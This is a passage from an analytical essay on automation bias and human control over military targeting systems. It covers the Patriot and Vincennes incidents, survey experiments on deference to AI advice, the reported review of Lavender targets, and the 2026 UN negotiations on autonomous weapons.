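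Suppose the system made two million observations of friendly aircraft and mistook one for a missile only once in a million observations. It would still make two mistakes. With the nine real missiles, that makes eleven engagements, of which about 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft, matching the rate of friendly fire that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Because real attacks were also very rare, an operator could be wrong to trust an alarm even if the system hardly ever made mistakes.

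The crews were poorly prepared to notice this. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss twenty years earlier.

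Perry World House argues that the main risks of military AI come from people relying on it too much, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology itself. The Patriot cases only partly support this. The crew did rely on the computer too much, but the identification equipment also performed "very poorly", which the Defense Science Board said training exercises had already shown. Even a more sceptical crew would have faced an aircraft that did not identify itself and an alarming symbol on the screen.

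### What happened on the *Vincennes*

The US Navy's inquiry into the *Vincennes* incident, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from a popular version of the story, in which a computer mistook an airliner for a fighter and the crew believed it.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The inquiry traced the identification to an operator who had probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft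 on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After that, the crew seem to have interpreted what they saw as the attack they expected, which is the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin cites. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

Automation bias explains this poorly, because the crew would have done better to rely on the machine. The machine's design still contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's altitude. He had to depend on what others told him in a noisy room full of frightened people. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays when he endorsed the inquiry's findings.

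Telling operators to trust the machine less would have been good advice in Kuwait but bad advice in the Gulf. Operators need a way to tell when to trust it, and neither crew had one that it could use in the time available.

### An experiment in nine countries

Accidents show that people can fail as supervisors, but not how often they do. Experiments can measure this, at least for the people and tasks they include. In the largest one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Participants saw pictures of partly or fully obscured aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones.

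In most of the real rounds, respondents then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right. They also measured how much respondents knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and whether they had used it.

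They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would think they understood it without knowing its limits. The results roughly fit this. Their model gives these chances that a respondent changed an answer after advice from the AI:

| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
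| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

However, changing an answer is not the same as automation bias, because some of the advice was right. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than tossing a coin, and anyone in that position should probably listen to a well-tested algorithm. The figures for the highest level of knowledge also come from very few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions completely correctly.

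Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and compared their switches from a wrong answer to a right one with their switches from right to wrong. Among those with little background in AI, about half of these switches were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. People with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they took advice.

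People switched more often on the advice of a human analyst than on that of an algorithm when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when it described the adviser as still in training. Some of what looks like excessive trust in AI may therefore be a general readiness to defer to any adviser who seems competent.

### A robot that advises at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave participants in a simulated drone mission worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, all with symbols marking the people there as enemies or civilians. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot disagreed with their answer half the time, at random, and agreed otherwise.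 Participants then answered a second time and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this twelve times and never learned whether they had been right.

The first experiment used 135 participants, mostly young students, who met either a life-sized robot or its image on a screen. The second used 423 American adults online and compared a humanoid with two machines that looked like equipment.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
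|---|---|---|
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people gave way in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that answered in a text box. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information. This effect would be hard to detect in a real operation, because an operator whose software confirms her mistake has no reason to reconsider it.

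Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult. Suppose a participant thought that she was right 65 per cent of the time and the robot 80 per cent. She would then expect them to agree in

0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 59 per cent

of cases, or about seven out of twelve, and the robot in fact agreed in six. On the same assumptions, the robot would be right in 68 per cent of disagreements, so she would be sensible to switch. Her mistake, if she made one, came earlier. The robot had told her only that it could process such images and that it was fallible, and nothing supported a figure like 80 per cent. Participants rated its ability well above their own all the same.

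More encouragingly, people whose first answer was right changed it less often than people whose first answer was wrong. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that the thought of killing civilians, even in a simulation, made them more careful.

### Would trained crews do better?

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their own data weaken this defence. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. A soldier who has practised for months should be more like the first group. Holbrook and colleagues are more cautious, and say that their task does not resemble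 real military procedures.

Training does not always reduce people's reliance on machines. The army trained its Patriot crews to rely on the system. In a study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. When a warning message falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the other engine instruments looked normal.

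Simulations with civilians can show that people readily follow unreliable advice even when they face no danger or pressure from a commander. They can also isolate causes. For example, participants were randomly assigned to robots, so the small difference between the humanoid and the text box probably reflects the robot's appearance and behaviour. But the simulations cannot give an error rate for a Patriot crew or a targeting staff. Those people know more than the participants did, but they may also be tired, frightened or afraid to contradict a superior, and these data do not show which effect is larger.

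### Lavender and the arithmetic of review

The most serious allegations about human review in an actual war concern Lavender, the Israeli army's targeting software. In April 2024 +972 Magazine published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. By their account, the army checked several hundred of these by hand, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man.

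The Israeli military denied this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less clearly over how people review its output. Overworked officers may skip an independent examination even if a rule requires it, so the statement about what analysts must do does not refute the officers' description of what they did. But no outsider can question the officers, inspect the sample or find out what the army counted as an error, so the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent remain allegations by people who say they were there.

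It is still worth working out what they would mean. Suppose software flags 1,000 people and 10 per cent of them are not militants. The number of people whom the reviewer wrongly approves is

people flagged × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If the reviewer catches half the errors, this is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 50 people. The table assumes that she also approves all 900 of the actual militants:

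| Share of errors the reviewer catches | People wrongly approved | Their share of everyone approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

A reviewer who checks only that the target is a man will catch only the errors in which the software flagged a woman. If those were 10 of 100 errors, 90 innocent people would stay on the list. A second reviewer with the same file and the same 20 seconds would remove few of them, because he would miss the same things. These figures exclude people killed because they were near a target.

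The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays at 10 per cent, which is unlikely, since the rate depends on how many militants there are to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 30,000 militants among a million people, and that the software marks 90 per cent of the militants and 0.3 per cent of everyone else. It marks 27,000 militants and 2,910 other people, so about 10 per cent of its marks are errors. If 10,000 militants remain a year later among the same number of people, it marks 9,000 of them and 2,970 others. The error rate has risen to about 25 per cent although the software is the same, and a reviewer who relies on last year's test would not know. To bring the share of wrongful approvals back down to 10 per cent, she would have to catch about two in three of the errors while still approving every militant the software marked.

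### Blame and moral agency

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. The pilots made the fatal errors, but the airline and the manufacturer had helped to make such errors likely.

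Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, expects blame to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation assigns responsibility by role beforehand. An intelligence officer with 20 seconds per target would be exposed to such blame, because his approval would be on record while the decision to give him so little time might not be. The Tornado inquiry avoided putting the blame on the crew. Its board noted that they had followed their rules, and it listed the fault in the aircraft, the computer's criteria, the training, the missing equipment and the planning of flight routes as contributory factors.

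People can also use the term to excuse too much. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, so they deserve some of the blame even though better screens would have helped. Whether an operator is a scapegoat depends on what she could have found out and done in the time she had.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz, who wrote with Renic that officers come to work as components of such systems, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that AI targeting systems harm their users' moral reasoning even before anything goes wrong. In most debates on autonomous weapons, people treat a weapon only as a tool that its user controls and can use well or badly. Schwarz thinks the weapon also shapes the user, because the software determines which objects operators notice, presents a short list of possible actions, and sets a pace. In her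 view, operators still press the button but lose the conditions they need for moral reasoning. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The army says that a soldier still chooses from the list of objects the software picks out. Schwarz is concerned about how working from such a list all day affects the soldier.

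Even an operator without automation bias, who trusts the software exactly as much as it deserves, might ask only whether the man on the screen is a combatant and never whether they should kill him. Wood and Rebera also warn that a system can correctly identify a lawful target but miss the facts that would make a decent soldier hold fire, as Orwell did.

Schwarz interprets how these systems work but does not measure their effects on users. The evidence for her claim is mixed. A random robot easily changed people's minds, which supports her, but people were reluctant to reclassify civilians as enemies, which suggests that they keep some moral concern when working at a screen. Older weapons also narrowed their users' view, since a radar operator in 1970 saw only dots. Her claim is most convincing when the software proposes targets faster than anyone can consider them, but a commander can change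 that pace.

### What helps

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures. They draw on cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence. The evidence for each of these measures is suggestive, but little of it comes from controlled tests on weapon crews.

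Training probably helps if it covers the machine's mistakes. The Tornado board thought one contributory factor was that the crew had not learned to identify false alarms. General familiarity with AI is less promising. Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI, but in his survey with Kahn, reliance on the AI peaked at about the average level of background in AI. A recruit who starts with none may therefore become more credulous before she becomes more careful. Wood and Rebera want to train soldiers' practical judgement instead of giving them more rules, and they think people can use up their judgement. If they are right, an operator should not use it up on hundreds of trivial confirmations before an important one.

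Interface design can make errors easier to see. An altitude reading on the captain's large screen might have saved Flight 655, and a display could show an operator why the software flagged someone and what evidence contradicts it. Designers can also make people think before they see the machine's answer, or show it only on request. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which these measures reduced overtrust. It is unclear how far this result applies to weapons. Participants in the drone simulation had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still deferred to it when it disagreed. An extra confirmation button would probably help even less. Longo warns that organisations turn oversight into dashboard prompts, which leave the operator formally responsible but without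 a practical chance to object.

An army could also measure how well its reviewers perform. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could test its reviewers with the files of people it knows to be civilians, provided that nobody could act on those files by mistake. This would replace the guess in the calculation with a measurement, and reviewers who knew that some were tests would have a reason to read the files.

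The evidence most directly supports slower defaults, since the Tornado would probably have survived a short delay. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control over Patriot's major actions. Delay also carries a risk, because the fast protocol had worked against ballistic missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. A system could use different defaults for different alarms, firing quickly at a ballistic missile but waiting for confirmation when it classifies something as a weapon that the enemy is not known to have.

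When analysts review a list of suspected militants, no incoming missile or aircraft forces them to decide in 20 seconds. Reviewing 1,000 names at that pace takes about five and a half hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 500 hours, or one working week for thirteen analysts. Some targets would escape in the meantime, and the extra time would be wasted if the files lacked the facts that could clear an innocent person, or if commanders reprimanded analysts for rejecting too many names.

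## Public opinion and the rules states have agreed

Although accidents and experiments can show which kinds of human control work, governments have to decide which kinds the law requires. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think the Martens Clause of 1899 should guide that decision, because it gives legal weight to what people find unconscionable.

### The Martens Clause

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates could not agree on how an occupying army might treat civilians who took up arms against it. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a sentence to cover whatever the treaty left out. Versions of it later entered the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their 1977 protocols, as the ICRC (2017) recounts. Under the 1977 version, which Human Rights Watch quotes at the start of a 2018 report on autonomous weapons, people in cases no treaty covers keep the protection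 of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

Human Rights Watch takes the Martens Clause to cover autonomous weapons, since no treaty deals with them specifically. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, used the clause to argue for a treaty requiring meaningful human control, which she considered effectively the same as banning weapons that lack it. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt had already argued in 2013 that the clause applies only where treaties leave gaps, and that they leave few because rules such as distinction apply to every weapon. Those rules do cover autonomous weapons, but no treaty settles whether a machine may apply them.

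In *Jus nascendi, Robotic Weapons and the Martens Clause*, a 2016 chapter of *Robot Law*, Asaro used the clause to argue that humanity and public conscience now support a new norm that people must keep control over lethal force. *Jus nascendi* means law that is still coming into being. The people who wrote the laws of war assumed that humans would decide whom to kill, so they had no reason to write a rule requiring it. The 2016 argument is more modest than Asaro's 2012 claim that existing law already implicitly requires human judgement. An emerging norm gives states a reason to write a treaty, but no court could convict an officer for breaking it.

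The Martens Clause has worked better as a reason for treaties than as a ban in its own right. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. A year earlier, states had banned blinding lasers under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before any army had used them widely, partly because many delegates found deliberately blinding soldiers abhorrent. Opponents of autonomous weapons would like to follow that precedent.

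### Opinion and conscience

Asaro denied that opinion polls measure public conscience. Conscience involves a sense of duty, while an opinion about how to spend the defence budget may not involve one. He thought polls could help show which way public conscience leans, but that a society also works it out through debate, scholarship, art and protest.

The distinction between conscience and opinion is sound, but campaigners can misuse it by quoting a poll as the voice of conscience when most people agree with them and dismissing it as opinion when most people don't. They need a test that they would accept before seeing the results. A reasonable one is whether people keep their view after they learn more about the weapons, and when keeping it would mean giving something up.

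Most people oppose lethal autonomous weapons when first asked about them. In December 2018, Ipsos polled adults in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average, 61 per cent opposed the use of these weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. Two years later, in 28 countries, the figures were 62 and 21 per cent, although in India supporters outnumbered opponents. About two-thirds of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, which seems closer to an objection of conscience than a fear of malfunctions would be. But the pollsters asked about use in war, not about a treaty, and mentioned none of the weapons' possible benefits.

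In two survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz gave Americans different scenarios involving autonomous weapons. Respondents were considerably more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that nobody should be too confident about what the public thinks of weapons it has never seen.

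Those two changes of mind deserve different treatment. Saving soldiers is a moral reason to use a weapon, as Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk implies, so someone who gives it weight has not abandoned her conscience. It may be prudent to have a weapon because a rival has it, but this does not show that it is morally permissible to let machines decide to kill. In any case, moral rules often protect people precisely when many others would rather make an exception. Well over a third of the American troops surveyed in Iraq would have allowed torture to save a comrade, and few lawyers think this weakens the ban on torture.

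### Nine countries in 2026

A larger survey separates lethal from non-lethal uses of AI, and advice from independent action. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, had Ipsos question 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7:

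| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies potential targets for future air strikes |
| Works with a person in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

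In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and gave their lowest rating to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Removing the person lowered support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

Even so, the average rating of the fully autonomous lethal system fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The midpoint of the 1 to 7 scale is 4, though Jungherr and colleagues give it as 3.5 in one place.) This looks very different from the earlier poll, in which 61 per cent opposed such weapons. The two surveys differ in countries, years and the question asked. Jungherr and colleagues described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which many people may picture as tanks.

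They also measured which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together. Someone who rated the benefits of AI for society one point higher rated its military uses about 0.45 points higher, and someone who scored one point higher on readiness to use military force rated them 0.17 points higher. The belief that machines must never decide over life and death was almost unrelated to the overall score. It was associated with lower ratings of the fully autonomous lethal system, but a favourable view of AI predicted those ratings about four times as strongly.

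These are correlations, so they do not show that enthusiasm for chatbots causes people to accept armed robots. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and India, where opinions may differ. But it gives Asaro some support, because people in nine very different countries single out the weapon he objects to, and those who object to it on principle do so for roughly his reason. The survey does not support the claim that the public conscience has already condemned autonomous weapons, since the public in most of these countries was lukewarm rather than opposed.

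### The law that already applies

Even without a special treaty, armies that use autonomous weapons must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review, and few publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway.

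Software updates make these reviews harder. Suppose lawyers approve a munition that targets forty types of radar. One update adds ten more types, and a later one lets the munition use a camera to recognise trucks. The camera surely calls for a new review, and the longer list perhaps does too. American and French diplomats named the review of modified weapons as an unresolved issue at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

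The US military also has to follow Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of appropriate human judgement. But the directive is an instruction from the Defense Department to its own staff, so a secretary of defense can loosen it without asking Congress or any other government. States can also withdraw from treaties, but they usually have to give public notice.

Some AI companies have set limits on military use. After protests by its employees, Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public dispute with the Pentagon over whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its product. A company's terms bind only its own customers, who can go to a competitor, and a weapon like the Harpy does not need an AI company's model. Anthropic gave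 unreliability as its reason, so its objection, unlike Asaro's, could disappear as the models improve.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most governments that want new rules favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others, but they disagree about what to prohibit. A cautious prohibition would clarify existing law more than change it, because it would cover only weapons that nobody can use lawfully now, such as one whose effects its user cannot confine to military targets.

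The ICRC (2026) wants to go further. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It has also called since 2021 for a prohibition on weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, and for limits on where and for how long the permitted ones may operate. Applied to four invented weapons, its proposal compares with existing law as follows:

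| Weapon | Existing law | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts military radars | Lawful if the particular attack follows the rules | Allowed, within limits |
| Drone that hunts soldiers in uniform | Possibly lawful, if it spares the wounded and those who surrender | Prohibited |
| Munition that attacks houses from which military radios transmit | Possibly lawful, if the houses really serve as military posts | Not allowed, because a house is military only through its use |
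| Weapon that rewrites its own targeting rules in the field | Unlawful if its user cannot direct it or limit its effects | Prohibited |

The ICRC's proposal would most affect attacks on the uniformed soldiers and the houses. A tank remains a military target whatever its crew is doing, but a soldier can surrender, and a house stops being a target when the soldiers leave it. The rule would keep machines from attacking targets whose status can change in ways that sensors may miss. It would burden an army whose enemy hides in houses, because people would have to select each target. The rule is less consistent as a defence of dignity, since a tank's crew may burn to death in an attack that no person decided on.

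### What the experts agreed in September 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2014, and any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations on binding rules at the previous Review Conference, in December 2021. An American proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct also found little support. The conference agreed only to ten days of talks in 2022, in which experts would consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures.

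In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the more specific task of formulating elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired thirty days of formal meetings over three years, and the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility.

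The group's description covers weapons based on what they can do, not what their makers designed them for, so a manufacturer could not escape it by promising that operators will always make the final decision. Before the group adopted the description, in den Bosch stated for the record that a formation picked out by the people planning an attack counts as their choice, whereas a weapon that picks individual targets from a general category is autonomous. His remarks are in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

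The group agreed that "control and human judgment" are necessary to comply with the law in armed conflict. Delegates had argued since at least 2025 over the longer phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The final wording leaves much undecided. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control over a weapon. On that reading, an officer who sends a munition to search farmland for radars, and cannot see or recall it, could say she exercised her judgement before launch.

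Reaching consensus also meant cutting some of the text. The day before the report was adopted, In den Bosch explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that he had dropped a whole paragraph because of one word. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Brazil later complained that the final report omitted the references to reliability, predictability and traceability found in all the earlier drafts, and that it did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Cuba regretted the loss of ethical considerations. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

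The most important omission is the word "predictability". Several of the proposed standards of human control require predictability, because a commander who cannot predict what her weapon will do can hardly judge whether an attack is lawful. The group kept a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That may have much the same effect in practice, but a government that wants to avoid the stricter reading can now point to the omission.

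### Why some governments oppose a treaty

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons, that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, and that these weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm. He agreed that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose how to exercise it.

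The United States argued that the experts needed more time to work out in more detail how existing rules apply to these weapons, if necessary in separate legal and technical subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other what they do to comply. This programme is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law is enough. If even the United States' well-funded military lawyers think that states still have to clarify how the law applies, a commander in the field can't be expected to know how to apply it.

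India warned against stigmatising a new technology and pointed out that states face different threats. Singapore objected that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the countries that have the most capable weapons. Türkiye had already said that the expert group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

Supporters of a treaty answered that more discussion would not bring agreement closer. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve the issues left open in September. Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements were useful because they showed exactly what states had to negotiate. Panama doubted that a group repeating the debates of the past ten years was worth its cost, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate, but warned against moving the subject out of the CCW, where the major military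 powers take part.

India's point about security has some merit, because a country that expects an invasion may need every drone it can get. But LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian, listed Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, even though Ukraine has more to lose than most countries from rules that hamper drones. Being at war evidently does not force a government to oppose such rules. The Ukrainian government may expect to manage under them, or it may hope that they would restrain Russia.

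### The Review Conference of November 2026

Many states already supported negotiations when the conference opened in Geneva. In September 2025, 42 states jointly declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had done so, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin.

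The conference opened on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words. Because of the procedural dispute, delegates never carried out the formal review of the convention for which the conference was named. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

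The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thoeni, said that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited Swiss radio and television. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), gave the word as "elaborate". Under either wording, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

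The parties have gone further than in 2021, when they agreed only to discuss possible measures. They now have a common description of the weapons and a deadline, but the deadline is only for a recommendation. The group also works by consensus, so a government that rejected binding rules in 2026 can reject them again in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who runs the legal advocacy group Lex International, criticised it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

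States unwilling to wait could negotiate without the objectors, either through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or in a separate process like those that produced the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Singapore's objection would then fully apply, because Russia, the United States and Israel would probably not join the treaty.

The 1997 landmine treaty suggests that a treaty can influence even countries that stay out of it. The United States never joined, yet its own forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But the treaty has proved fragile. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left it because they fear a Russian attack, and in 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Armies could give up landmines without losing much, but many expect autonomous weapons to decide future wars. Landmines are also easy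 to recognise, while an inspector who examines the wreck of a drone may be unable to tell whether a person chose its target.
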